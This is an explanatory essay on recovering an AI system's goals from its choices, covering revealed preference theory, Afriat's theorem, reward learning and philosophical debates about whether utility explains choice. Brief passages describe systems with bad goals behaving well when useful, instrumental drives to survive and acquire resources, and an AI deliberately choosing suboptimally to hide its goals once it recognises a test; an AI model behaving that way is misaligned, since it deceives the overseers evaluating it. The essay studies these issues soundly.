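# Recovering an AI's goals from its choices when it has several interrelated goals

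## Choices, utility and goals: the question and the terms

Researchers often study an AI system through its choices. They give a language model pairs of outcomes and ask which it would rather bring about, or they watch a software agent work through a task. Then they fit numbers to the choices, with higher numbers for the options the system picked. A short list of numbers can summarise thousands of choices this way. But researchers usually want to know the system's goals, and it is unclear how much the numbers help with that. It is even less clear when the system has several goals, because goals can compete, depend on one another or serve one another, and a single number per option has to reflect all of these relations.

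Levine (2026) points out in *Math for AI safety* that the same drone could carry a pizza or a bomb, depending on its goal. Watching a system behave well may not reveal its goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) argues that successful behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good goals as systems grow more capable, since a system with bad goals may behave well because doing so is useful to it.

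### Preferences and utility

A preference ranks one option above another, as when Sam prefers cappuccino to tea. It always involves two options, unlike a judgement such as "cappuccino is good". *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (Dietrich and List, 2012) describes two camps in the ongoing dispute over what preferences are. Behaviourists hold that talk of preferences only re-describes behaviour, while mentalists hold that preferences are real but, like electrons, can't be observed directly. A revealed preference is one that an observer ascribes to an agent based solely on what it chooses from the available options. If Sam takes the cappuccino when he could have had tea, the observer ascribes to him a preference for cappuccino, regardless of what he was thinking.

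A utility function assigns numbers to options so that preferred options get higher numbers. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, explains it with a sheet of lined paper. Jill writes down her options, better ones on higher lines, ties on the same line. This works if her preferences are complete (every option finds a place) and transitive (if she ranks x at least as high as y, and y at least as high as z, she ranks x at least as high as z). She can then number the lines however she likes, so long as higher lines get higher numbers. Suppose Sam ranks cappuccino above black coffee and black coffee above tea. The utilities 3, 2 and 1 represent his ranking, and so do 100, 7 and 0. Utility of this sort, ordinal utility, carries the order and nothing else, so the big gap between 100 and 7 has no meaning. (A theorem of the economist Sydney Afriat states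 when a finite record of purchases fits some utility function at all.)

Choices between gambles also reveal the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities. Set Sam's utility for tea at 0 and for cappuccino at 1, and suppose he is indifferent between a black coffee for certain and a gamble with a 70% chance of cappuccino and a 30% chance of tea. Black coffee then has a utility of 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7, so the step from tea to black coffee is more than twice the step from black coffee to cappuccino. The values for tea and cappuccino were arbitrary. With 5 for tea and 15 for cappuccino, black coffee would get 12, and the ratio between the two steps would be the same. Choices between gambles therefore determine utility except for its scale and zero point, which are also arbitrary when temperature is measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. This result needs further conditions, chiefly independence,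 which requires that if two gambles differ in only one prize, the agent's preference between the gambles matches its preference between those prizes.

A quantity is identifiable when the data determine it, up to specifiable differences that don't matter for the purpose at hand. Sam's choices between pairs of drinks identify his ranking but not how much he prefers one drink to another. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) includes a case where a learner estimates a person's hidden utility from her preferences and gets a curve that differs from the original but generates the same preferences.

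*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes someone who can stay in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, or move to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not find them equally good. The options are then incomparable for her. Giving each option a single utility number cannot represent this, because two numbers are either equal or one is larger.

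### Reward, return and noisy choice

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error, and developers score its behaviour with a reward function, which assigns a number to each step. The return is the discounted sum of these rewards, meaning that later steps count for less. For example, a delivery robot might get −1 for every minute on the way and +10 on arrival, with each step counting for 0.9 times as much as the one before. If the robot arrives in the third minute, its rewards are −1, −1 and +10, and its return is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2. A single number per step is a scalar reward. A vector reward is a list of numbers per step, one for each goal, such as saving time or not spilling coffee.

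Zhi-Xuan and colleagues complain that researchers shift between several meanings of "reward": how desirable a state is in itself, how useful it is for reaching other states, a biological learning signal, and a goal. It also matters whether developers wrote the reward function and trained the system on it, or an observer inferred it afterwards from what the system did. Inferring a reward function from observed behaviour in a sequential task is called inverse reinforcement learning. For example, someone who watches a robot go the long way round every carpet might infer that each step on carpet carries a negative reward. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, cites the standard formulation, which makes the strong assumption that the observed behaviour is optimal.

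Preference-based reward learning starts from comparisons instead. People, or other models, judge which of two behaviours or answers is better, and a program fits a reward function to the judgements. Because judges waver, the fit needs an assumption about how reward relates to the chance of winning a comparison. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate sports teams from match results:

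$$P(x \text{ preferred to } y) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r(x)-r(y)))}$$

Suppose two answers have rewards r(x) = 2 and r(y) = 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that x wins 1/(1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. Adding 10 to both rewards leaves the prediction at 73%, because only the difference enters the formula. Doubling both rewards raises it to 88%. Under this model, choice probabilities therefore determine the unit of reward but not its zero point.

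The unit of utility depends on how noisy we assume the choices are. A more general rule, Boltzmann rationality, makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(β × expected utility), where β runs from zero (random choice) towards infinity (always the best option). With two options and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. Halving all the utilities and doubling β leaves every prediction unchanged. When the judges compare whole stretches of behaviour, the common approach replaces r(x) and r(y) with the sum of the rewards along each stretch.

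### Goals and the relations among them

A goal is something that an agent's behaviour is organised to bring about or maintain. The section *Preference* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* describes a robot with both kinds of goal. It should deliver coffee and a banana to Sam, and never make a mess or hurt anyone along the way.

Many people would object that software has no goals and that the goals belong to whoever runs it. Levine agrees about calculators, but for AI agents he favours the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and aims. He wants mathematicians to define "goal" and "belief" precisely enough to make them measurable. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues, however, that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively,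 and that a high score only shows that some formal model fits the system well.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves another goal. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, illustrate the difference with Alice, whose AI assistant sees her pick vegetables over ice cream. She may like the taste of vegetables, or she may dislike it and eat them for her health. In the first case the assistant should cook vegetables more often, and in the second it should look for a healthier ice cream. The debate on AI risk also uses this distinction. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several versions of the claim that a few instrumental goals, such as surviving and acquiring resources, serve almost any final goal. If that is right, seeing a system gather resources reveals little about its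 final goal.

The set of an agent's goals together with the relations among them is its goal structure. Five relations matter most.

Goals trade off when more of one means less of another. A doctor has to weigh suffering, life expectancy, quality of life and cost, and cannot get the best of each. The simplest way to formalize this is to score each consideration, multiply each score by a weight, and add the results.

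Adding up the utilities of separate goals gives the wrong result when the goals are complements, meaning that an improvement in one is worth more when the other is already well met. A subtitling system, for example, needs both the right words and the right timing. Perfect words that appear ten seconds late help nobody, and neither do wrong words that appear on time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) notes that adding separate utilities requires strong assumptions of independence, and complements violate them.

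One goal can also take priority over another. Hausman's car buyer, Helen, ranks cars by fuel efficiency and looks at acceleration only to break ties, so no amount of acceleration makes up for even the smallest loss of efficiency. This is called a lexicographic preference because dictionaries order words the same way, by the first letter and then the next. Ordinary utility numbers can reproduce Helen's ranking of a finite list of cars, but not a ranking where both qualities vary continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Preferences* mentions this last result, which is due to the economist Gérard Debreu.

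One goal may be a means to another. A delivery robot, for example, charges its battery only so that it can keep making deliveries.

Context can also determine which goal is active. Hausman has no preference between coffee and beer as such. He chooses coffee with his cereal at seven in the morning, and beer after mowing the lawn on a hot afternoon. One might say that he has two goals, waking up and cooling off, and that the time of day determines which one is active. Economists deal with this by including the context in the description of the option, so that morning coffee and afternoon coffee count as different options. Without limits, this method would let any pattern of choice count as consistent. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, which is a cycle. If "x when the alternative is y" and "x when the alternative is z" count as two options, the cycle disappears.

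An observer sees none of these relations directly. Philosophers distinguish partial preferences, which rank options in one respect, from total preferences, which rank them all things considered, and a choice reflects the total preference. In Hausman's example, Bonnie would enjoy a night out but stays home because she promised to babysit. Economists would record that she preferred to stay home. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling human decisions in three stages. A person evaluates the options under each of her values, combines the evaluations into one ranking as far as she can, and then decides. In this model, trade-offs and priorities belong to the second stage and may not exist before it. The philosopher Robert Nozick thought that people assign weights to their reasons while deciding, rather than discovering existing weights. If he was right, some choices have no prior goal structure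 for an observer to recover.

### What the numbers could be good for

Suppose an AI agent can write a report in three ways, and an observer scores each for accuracy and speed, with higher numbers for better results. Option A is accurate but slow and gets (4, 1), option B gets (3, 3), and option C gets (1, 4). When the observer offers the options in pairs, the agent chooses B over A, A over C and B over C. These choices consistently rank B first, A second and C third. Utilities of 3 for B, 2 for A and 1 for C fit that ranking, but so do utilities of 50, 49 and 0.

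Such numbers predict a choice of B when all three options are available. They can't predict choices involving a fourth option with scores of (2, 4), because the observer has attached them only to three labels. That prediction needs a rule that computes utility from the scores, and a fair test of the rule needs choices that weren't used to fit it. *Utility Engineering* (2025) reports a large test of this general kind. It gave 23 language models forced choices between outcomes, fitted a utility model to each one's answers and measured how accurately the utility model predicted test comparisons. Accuracy rose with the size of the language model. The paper describes the utility function as an increasingly accurate "global explanation" of the preferences, though the accuracy measured in this test was predictive.

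Utility numbers that fit an agent's choices do not necessarily explain them. An explanation would identify what causes a choice, and hence what would change it. Saying "The agent chose B because B has utility 3" only repeats that B is at the top of its ranking. Hausman warns against the same mistake in the example of Jill, whose reason for picking a banana over an apple is not that the banana contains more utility. Choices also depend on beliefs. To infer a model's preferences from its play in games, *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) separates the utility of an outcome from the value of an action, which depends on what the partner will do and on the rounds still to come. If the assumptions about the partner change, an action's value can change while the preferences stay the same.

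Even a correct explanation of a choice may not show the goal structure behind it. Suppose we learn that Alice chose the vegetables because she believes they are good for her. This leaves open whether she values health for its own sake or wants it so she can run a marathon in spring, and whether health takes strict priority over taste or merely outweighed it at lunch. If health merely outweighed taste, a good enough ice cream would change her order, but if health takes strict priority, she would not switch to any ice cream that is worse for her, however good it tastes.

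## The view that a utility function is all we need

Many economists would say that it isn't their job to explain why Alice ordered the vegetables. These behaviourists think that once a utility function fits the pattern of her choices and helps predict what she will order next, there is nothing more to learn about her preferences.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson set out to remove utility from economics. Most economists thought utility couldn't be measured, and he worried about building a science on such a quantity. As Beck (2024) recounts in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, Samuelson wanted to derive the laws of consumer demand from restrictions on observable choices alone. His restriction, now called the weak axiom of revealed preference, is that if an agent buys basket x when it could have afforded a different basket y, it never buys y when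 it can afford x.

The weak axiom compares only two baskets at a time, so it doesn't rule out some longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z and z over x. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker proposed a stronger axiom that rules out cycles of any length, and showed that an agent who satisfies it buys as if it were maximising some utility function. The programme had begun as an attempt to abolish utility, but in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct a utility function from a finite list of purchases.

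Afriat's theorem uses a version that allows for ties, the generalised axiom of revealed preference. Write p·x for the cost of basket x at prices p, and suppose that an agent bought baskets x₁, x₂, …, xₙ at prices p₁, p₂, …, pₙ. The axiom requires that

$$p_1\cdot x_2 \le p_1\cdot x_1,\ \ldots,\ p_{n-1}\cdot x_n \le p_{n-1}\cdot x_{n-1} \quad\text{imply}\quad p_n\cdot x_1 \ge p_n\cdot x_n$$

The inequalities on the left mean that the agent could have afforded the next basket in the chain each time, but bought the current one instead. It has therefore ranked x₁ at least as high as xₙ, if only indirectly. The inequality on the right means that it did not buy xₙ when x₁ was cheaper.

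Afriat's theorem states that a finite record of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when some utility function fits every purchase, assuming that more of any good is always better. Both conditions hold exactly when one can find a number uₖ and a positive number λₖ for each purchase k, such that every pair of purchases k and s satisfies

$$u_s - u_k \le \lambda_k\, p_k\cdot(x_s - x_k)$$

Here uₖ is the utility of the basket and λₖ is the utility of a little extra money on that day. The inequality limits how much better basket s can be than basket k, since otherwise the agent would have bought something closer to s. A computer can check all the inequalities at once. According to *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (Krishnamurthy, 2025), N purchases give about N² inequalities in 2N unknowns, so 100 purchases give roughly 10,000 inequalities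 in 200 unknowns.

### A worked case with two purchases

Suppose an AI research agent spends credits on web searches and hours of computing time. On Monday a search costs 2 credits and an hour costs 1, and the agent buys 2 searches and 6 hours. On Tuesday a search costs 1 credit and an hour costs 2, and it buys 4 searches and 1 hour. The test requires the cost of each basket on each day.

| | Monday's basket (2 searches, 6 hours) | Tuesday's basket (4 searches, 1 hour) |
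|---|---|---|
| At Monday's prices | 10 (bought) | 9 |
| At Tuesday's prices | 14 | 6 (bought) |

On Monday the agent could have bought Tuesday's basket for one credit less than it spent, so it revealed a preference for Monday's basket. On Tuesday, Monday's basket would have cost 14 credits and the agent spent only 6, so Tuesday's purchase does not contradict that preference and the record passes the consistency test.

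To construct a utility function, set both values of λ to 1. Afriat's inequalities then require that the utility of Monday's basket exceed that of Tuesday's by at least 1 and at most 8. Let the utilities be 2 and 0. Afriat's formula gives the utility of any basket of s searches and h hours as the smaller of two numbers:

$$U(s,h)=\min\{\,2+(2s+h-10),\ \ 0+(s+2h-6)\,\}$$

Monday's basket gets the smaller of 2 and 8, which is 2, and Tuesday's gets the smaller of 1 and 0, which is 0. On Monday, no basket within the budget of 10 credits can score above 2, because the first number exceeds 2 only if the basket costs more than 10. By the same reasoning, nothing the agent could afford on Tuesday scores above 0, so the function fits both purchases.

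If Tuesday's prices were instead 3 credits for a search and 1 for an hour, and the baskets stayed the same, the agent would pay 13 credits for Tuesday's basket when Monday's would have cost only 12. Afriat's inequalities would then require each basket to have a higher utility than the other, which is impossible, so the agent would fail the test.

If Monday's and Tuesday's prices are the original ones, and on Wednesday both goods cost 1 credit and the agent has 6 credits to spend, the function above predicts 4 searches and 2 hours. But the utility of Monday's basket could also have been 4 instead of 2, which would change the prediction to 3 of each. The two purchases rule out only one way of spending the 6 credits, buying 6 searches. The agent could have bought 6 searches on Tuesday but chose 4 searches and 1 hour, which would cost only 5 credits on Wednesday.

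For this reason Krishnamurthy recommends estimating a set of utility functions and giving a range for each prediction. More purchases narrow the range if prices vary. If prices stayed fixed and only the budget changed, an agent that spent its whole budget every day could never fail the test, whatever it bought. A finite record also cannot show that the agent's own utility is discontinuous or lacks diminishing returns, because if any utility function of the required kind fits the record, so does a continuous one with diminishing returns.

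### Three meanings of revealed preference theory

This mathematics doesn't settle what a preference is. Beck distinguishes three meanings of "revealed preference theory". As a research programme, it is the set of tools just described, which anyone can use. As a thesis about evidence, it is the claim that economists should consider only what people choose, and not questionnaires or brain scans. As a thesis about what preferences are, it is the claim that "the agent prefers x to y" just means that the agent would choose x in certain circumstances where y is available.

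The thesis about what preferences are is narrower than the behaviourism that once dominated psychology, because it applies only to "preference" as a technical term in economics. An economist who accepts it can still mean her state of mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. The thesis also supports the one about evidence, because if preferences are patterns of choice, it seems reasonable to study them through choices alone.

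Someone who fits a utility function to a language model's answers is using the tools of the research programme. To conclude that the function captures everything about the model's preferences, they must also accept the thesis about what preferences are.

### The case for leaving the mind out

Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer wrote the best-known recent defence of this view, *The case for mindless economics*, in response to neuroeconomists who wanted to test economic models against physiological and psychological evidence. Dietrich and List find three claims in it: that economic theories should be tested only against choices, that two theories that imply the same choices are the same theory, and that a theory should represent choices, ideally as the maximisation of some function.

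Their main argument, in passages quoted in Noahpinion's *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015), is that brain scans may inspire a theory of choice but don't matter once it has been proposed, because economic data consist of choices. They argue that no doctor can find out how averse a patient is to risk by examining her body, and that only her choices reveal it. If a theory based on brain scans predicts new choices, economists can test it on choices, and if it predicts the same choices as the old theory, it adds nothing. Econlib (2006) illustrates the sensible core of the essay by pointing out that a new study of cats could never refute a theorem about prime numbers, because the two are about different things.

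The economist Noah Smith, who writes Noahpinion, is not convinced by this view. In his example, stock prices may swing because investors' appetite for risk changes or because their expectations are irrational, and we can't tell which from price data alone. But if surveys of investors' expectations predicted prices, one could make money by running them. So even someone who cares only about predicting choices has reason to use other kinds of evidence, because it can improve the predictions. By the same logic, a measurement inside an AI system would be worth having if it predicted the system's choices better than its past choices do.

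The game theorist Ken Binmore also defends the view, and he calls the mistake in the example of Jill and her banana the "causal utility fallacy". He holds that an option gets the higher number because the agent chooses it. Hausman, who gave that example, rejects the view, so the two sides can agree about the numbers and still disagree about whether they represent an underlying preference.

Another argument for this view is that it makes decision theory more general. Thoma (2021), in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, observes that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of obligation or after long deliberation. Psychologists disagree about how people choose, but they agree that the process varies with the circumstances. Researchers have also applied decision theory to rats, pigeons and monkeys, whose psychology presumably differs from ours. If we treat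 the process as a black box, one theory covers all these cases, as long as the agent responds consistently to what it believes or registers about its options. The theory would apply to far fewer agents if preferences had to be consciously formed judgements.

Beck replies that we can treat the process as a black box and still hold that preferences are mental states. Functionalists define a mental state by its causal role, meaning its causes and effects. Different machinery can play the same role in a person, a pigeon or a computer, so a functionalist does not need to know the machinery either. This reply seems right as far as generality is concerned. The black-box argument gives us a reason to study choices before we have a theory of the mechanism, but it does not show that a preference is only a pattern of choice.

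### Coffee, tea and how finely to describe an option

Thoma also argues against functionalism, starting with an example about her own breakfast. She drinks coffee one morning and tea the next, although both are available on both days. Her flatmate can easily explain this. She chose coffee on the first day because she prefers the taste, and tea on the second because she had an important meeting and thought tea would leave her less nervous.

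Suppose the flatmate tries to fit a preference ranking to these choices, with the options "Johanna drinks coffee" and "Johanna drinks tea". She chose each over the other, so the only ranking that fits is a tie, unless her preferences changed overnight or she acted against them. But he knows it isn't a tie, because she would have made the same choice each morning even if she had had to look for the drink she wanted.

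He therefore has to describe the options in more detail, for example as "tea before an important meeting" and "coffee on a day without one". To predict her choices on other mornings, he would probably also need to include how good the coffee is, whether the milk is running out, whether she is in a hurry and whether she is trying to impress a guest who drinks tea. The preferences in his model rank these detailed outcomes, while the desires in his everyday explanation were much coarser: she likes the taste of coffee, and she wants to stay calm.

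Thoma concludes that the preferences of decision theory are poor candidates for mental states. On an ordinary morning she reaches for the coffee because she likes it, and there is little reason to think she also has an attitude towards having coffee on a day without meetings when there is enough milk. Her coarse desires explain the choice, and an observer can infer them from the pattern of detailed preferences whether or not those preferences exist in her mind. Beck counters that a functionalist could identify the preference with the whole, mostly unconscious mechanism that leads her to choose coffee on some days and tea on others. Thoma considers this move but thinks it explains nothing further, so she prefers the simpler theory. If she is right, an agent's goals are its coarse desires, and the utility function is at most evidence about them.

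The case also raises the question of which details belong in the description. *In defence of revealed preference theory* (Thoma, 2020) allows the observer to consult the agent's beliefs about its options, conceding to critics that choices reveal preferences only in combination with beliefs. As Beck reports Thoma's rule, the description must be consistent with those beliefs and must include any feature that changes the choice when the agent believes it to be present. Taken literally, this rule would also remove Jack's cycle, since the alternative on offer is a feature that changes his choice. Finer descriptions make an agent look more consistent, but they leave fewer past choices that bear on a new one.

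### Black boxes in AI

The view suits AI researchers because they can start without settling whether a language model has desires, or whether anything inside it counts as a preference. Outside testers often can't access a system's internals, but they can still offer it options and record what it picks, which is how *Utility Engineering* obtained its utility functions.

Krishnamurthy applies Afriat's test to another kind of black box, an adversary's radar. A "cognitive" radar adapts to its target, for example by changing its waveform or how long it dwells on one spot. The observer flies a drone and varies its manoeuvres, which play the role of prices, while the radar's responses play the role of purchases. If the responses satisfy Afriat's inequalities, they are consistent with a radar that maximises some utility function under a constraint. The observer can then estimate a set of such functions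 and predict how the radar will respond next, without opening the radar or knowing its software.

This method first checks whether any utility function fits the observed behaviour, whereas standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the behaviour is optimal. The observer also probes the system, and can choose manoeuvres that make a wrong verdict less likely. Krishnamurthy extends the test to noisy observations and to groups of radars that may be coordinating. He also asks how a radar could hide its utility function from such a test by deliberately making suboptimal choices. An AI system that recognised a test could do the same, and its recorded choices would then be a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

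### Prediction without a mechanism

The view is mainly useful for prediction. Beck quotes the economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel on the usual procedure. Economists pick a family of utility functions with a few adjustable parameters, estimate the parameters from the menus on which they have data, and predict that the agent will take the option with the highest utility on any other menu. The choice of family can matter a great deal when data are scarce. In the example of the research agent's Wednesday, two functions fitted the record equally well but predicted different baskets.

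Some defenders claim that a utility function also explains choices, in a modest sense. The economist Ian Little argued in 1949 (quoted by Thoma) that a map of England explains the terrain of England even though the mapmaker drew it from the terrain alone. Similarly, *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (Vredenburgh 2020) argues that revealed preferences explain choices by unifying them, so that a single choice makes sense as part of a larger pattern. These explanations do not identify a mechanism inside the agent that produces its choices.

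## The objection that revealed preferences explain nothing

Many philosophers of economics think this missing mechanism is a serious defect. If a preference is only a pattern of choice, they say, then an agent's preferences cannot explain its choices. Some arguments for this objection are much better than others.

### Circularity

Suppose we say that a customer ordered the falafel because she preferred it. If this means that she compared the dishes and the comparison led her to order the falafel, we have named a cause. But if it only means that she chooses falafel when other dishes are available, we have said that she chose it because she chose it. Beck likewise argues that an event can't cause itself, so if preferences are identical with choices, they can't cause choices.

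Binmore accepts this conclusion because he thinks the theory is meant to predict choices. His "Causal Utility Fallacy" concerns explanations that cite utility, but he also rejects explanations that cite preferences. *Causal Explanation and Revealed Preferences* (Vredenburgh 2023) quotes his example of Pandora, who chooses b over a. He writes that it "isn't even true" that she does so "because she prefers b to a". Critics answer that economists regularly cite preferences as causes, and that his definition would make all those explanations empty.

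The economist Amartya Sen raised another objection to the definition in "Rational Fools" (1977). If whatever people choose counts as what they prefer, and satisfying their preferences counts as serving their interests, then a consistent egoist and a consistent altruist are both maximising their own utility, whatever their motives. Sen was especially interested in what he called commitment, where people act on a principle even though another option would leave them better off. Bonnie's promise to babysit may be an example.

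Hausman instead treats a preference as a ranking in the agent's mind that takes into account everything she cares about, including promises. These rankings combine with beliefs to cause choices. Beck defends this kind of view but notes that it also has trouble explaining single choices. If the ranking already includes every consideration, it is almost true by definition that people choose what they rank highest, so "She ordered the falafel because she ranked it highest, all things considered" doesn't explain much either.

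The circularity argument shows only that a preference can't explain a choice if the preference is nothing more than that choice. A general pattern might still explain a particular case, as a glass's fragility explains why it broke when it fell off the table. That explanation isn't deep, but it does rule out another one, that the glass was sturdy and broke because someone hit it with a hammer.

### Belief

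Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because he thinks it is avocado cream. An observer who concludes that he prefers wasabi to the other food on the table will wrongly expect him to do it again. Beck takes this example from Thoma. Hausman and others conclude from such cases that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows what the chooser believes. The same is true of AI agents. An agent that deletes a folder may aim to get rid of the data, or it may have wrongly registered that a backup exists. The recorded choice is the same in both cases, but the two agents will behave differently once they learn that there is no backup.

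Behaviourists can reply that beliefs are part of the circumstances of a choice. Saying that Sam prefers avocado cream to wasabi then means that he takes the avocado cream whenever he believes that both are in front of him. The philosopher Francesco Guala thinks this reply defeats the purpose, because behaviourists wanted to do without psychological concepts and belief is one.

Thoma is willing to make that concession, as long as it admits only beliefs and not motives. Her rule, described earlier, includes a feature in an option's description if the agent's belief that the option has that feature changes the choice. Beck objects that this rule implicitly relies on motives. Sam believes many things about the spoonful, such as that it is green, came from a white bowl and is avocado. Only the last belief affects what he does, and the obvious explanation is that he cares about the taste and not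 about the bowl. Other philosophers have proposed including exactly the features that the agent's preferences respond to. Beck argues that an observer must look for the same information to apply Thoma's rule, so the two proposals differ only in wording.

Beck is probably right about why some features matter and others don't. But an observer can find out which ones matter without knowing why, for example by serving the same food in a blue bowl and watching what Sam does. Thoma's rule is therefore usable even if it works because of motives. The argument from belief shows that choices alone are not enough. Anyone who infers an AI system's preferences also needs evidence about what the system believes its options are.

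### Triviality

Any behaviour fits some utility function if we describe outcomes in enough detail. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used this fact against a common argument about advanced AI, which starts from the observation that inconsistent agents waste resources. Suppose Jack prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. If he starts with y, he would pay a penny to swap it for x, another to swap x for z and a third to swap z for y, which he had at the start. Capable agents will presumably avoid this, so they will act as if they maximise expected utility. The conclusion is that they will pursue goals, possibly at our expense.

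Shah rejects the last step. Grace (2021) illustrates his point with a creature that just twitches on the ground. Its utility function might be 1 if it does what it in fact does in each situation, and 0 otherwise. The creature then maximises its utility perfectly, but few people would say it is pursuing a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes the general point that any history of behaviour is coherent, because the agent could have a utility function that ranks that history above all others.

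Suppose a robot can twitch left or right and we record 20 twitches. There are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible sequences. For each one there is a utility function that gives it 1 and gives all the others 0, so learning that the robot maximises some utility function doesn't rule out any sequence. After we have watched ten twitches, 1,024 of these functions still fit, one for each way the other ten could go, so they don't help us predict the rest. To specify the right function, we would have to write down the whole sequence, which would take as much space as the record we wanted to summarise.

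Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the same problem for a shopper who buys ten apples and then two oranges. A utility function that gives apples a higher value than oranges fits her purchases, but so does one that assigns a utility of one to exactly that sequence.

One reply is to prefer simple utility functions. Suppose a second robot moves around a floor of 25 squares and always ends up at its charger. Five yes-or-no answers are enough to specify which square has utility 1. This short description predicts where the robot will head from each of the other 24 squares, and that it will look for a way round if we put a box in its path. Ronny Fernandez argues similarly in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*. He grants that every object in the universe perfectly maximises some utility function, but argues that if it is a good idea for you to model a system as a maximiser,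 its behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to you. Nobody would gain anything by modelling the twitching robot this way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that agents have limited computing power, which makes utility functions that are very hard to maximise less plausible.

Another reply is to fix the description of outcomes in advance. If an outcome consists only of what Jack holds at the end and how much money he has left, no utility function fits his three trades unless we allow him to value the trading itself. Afriat's test contains a restriction of this sort. It was possible for the research agent to fail the test because its utility could depend only on the number of searches and hours. How developers train a system can also justify such a restriction. If they reward it for results, training will tend to weed out behaviour that uses up resources only to return the system to where it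 started.

Both replies work, but they show that saying a system "maximises" a utility function adds very little information. Behaviour can refute the claim that the function is short, or that it depends only on certain outcomes, but not the claim that some utility function exists. A utility function fitted to an AI system's choices is therefore informative only to the extent that the researchers restricted the candidates beforehand, and readers need to know how they did so.

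### Dispositions as causes

Vredenburgh responds to the charge of circularity by identifying a preference with a disposition rather than a choice. The disposition is a simple rule that leads the agent to the same option across a certain type of context. She also assumes a counterfactual account of causation, on which a disposition helps to cause behaviour if the behaviour would have been different had the disposition been different.

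Her main example is a model of segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling published in 1971. Dogs and cats live on a grid, with at most one animal in each square. Each animal stays where it is if at least a threshold share of its neighbours, say 40%, are of its own species. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square where that is true. Suppose a dog has five neighbours, two of them dogs. That is exactly 40%, so it stays. If one of those two dogs leaves, only one of the four remaining neighbours is a dog, or 25%, so the first dog leaves too. Its departure may push other dogs below their thresholds.

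Vredenburgh reports that when the two groups are about equal in size and share a threshold, the animals end up in a random pattern if the threshold is below one third and segregated if it is above. They segregate even at a threshold of 40%, although every animal would then be content to live in the minority. If all the animals in the model had a threshold of 30% instead, they would not segregate. On a counterfactual account of causation, this makes the thresholds a cause of the segregation. The thresholds are only dispositions, since the model contains nothing about what dogs think of cats. It also leaves out house prices, incomes and discriminatory institutions, so it can explain segregation in a real city only where these matter little.

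Vredenburgh thinks the two sides have misunderstood each other because they mean different things by "choices". The thresholds explain the pattern that many moves produce, but she allows that psychological reasons often better explain why a single individual chose a particular option, because they also apply to options the individual has never faced.

A causal explanation can be true but poor. A car moves because the driver pressed the pedal, but we learn more from an account of the engine. Vredenburgh judges explanations by their generality. If a bowling ball of any colour would knock over the pins, we shouldn't say that they fell because the ball was blue. She argues that, by this standard, dispositions explain well under three conditions.

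First, different states of mind can produce the same disposition, and the result doesn't depend on which one did. One person may move because he is a racist, and another because she wants at least 40% of her neighbours to belong to her own group, though she likes living among people unlike herself. The resulting pattern is the same. Similarly, hundreds of trading programs from different developers might all sell when a price falls by 5%, some because they follow a fixed rule and others because they forecast further losses. Their shared disposition explains a crash better than the inner workings of any one program.

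A disposition can also explain behavior well when we can't separate the agent's contribution from that of its surroundings. Herbert Simon, an economist and AI pioneer, gave the example of an ant walking home across a beach. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, but the complexity comes from the beach. Similarly, traders can react to prices without knowing any of the facts that moved those prices.

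The remaining condition is that the environment leaves the agent little choice. Firms in a competitive market have to pursue profit to survive, so we can predict much of their behavior while knowing little about their managers.

These conditions, under which revealed preferences explain behaviour best, also make it hard to learn an AI system's goals from its choices. If many motives would produce the same disposition, we can't identify the motive from the disposition. If the environment dictates the behaviour, we can learn little about the agent from what it does.

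### Beck's reply

Beck thinks that such attempts to rehabilitate revealed preferences fail. He is answering a 2020 article by Vredenburgh and does not discuss her three conditions, but his arguments still matter for the general idea that preferences can be both patterns of choice and causes.

Hausman begins with the independence condition on gambles. It implies that someone prefers coffee to tea if and only if she prefers a gamble that gives her coffee on heads and nothing on tails to the same gamble with tea. Hausman reads this causally, so that her preference between the drinks determines her preference between the gambles. This reading makes sense if preferences are mental states, because one state can produce both choices. If preferences are choices, her choice of coffee has to cause her choice of gamble.

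To test this claim, suppose we change only her choice of drink, by jogging her arm so that her hand closes on the tea. Whatever produces her choices is still the same, so she will still pick the coffee gamble. The two choices go together because they have a common cause, as do a barometer's fall and the rain that follows. Moving the barometer's needle would not bring rain. A behaviourist could insist that changing her choice properly means changing whatever produces it. Beck replies that this position is then hard to distinguish from functionalism.

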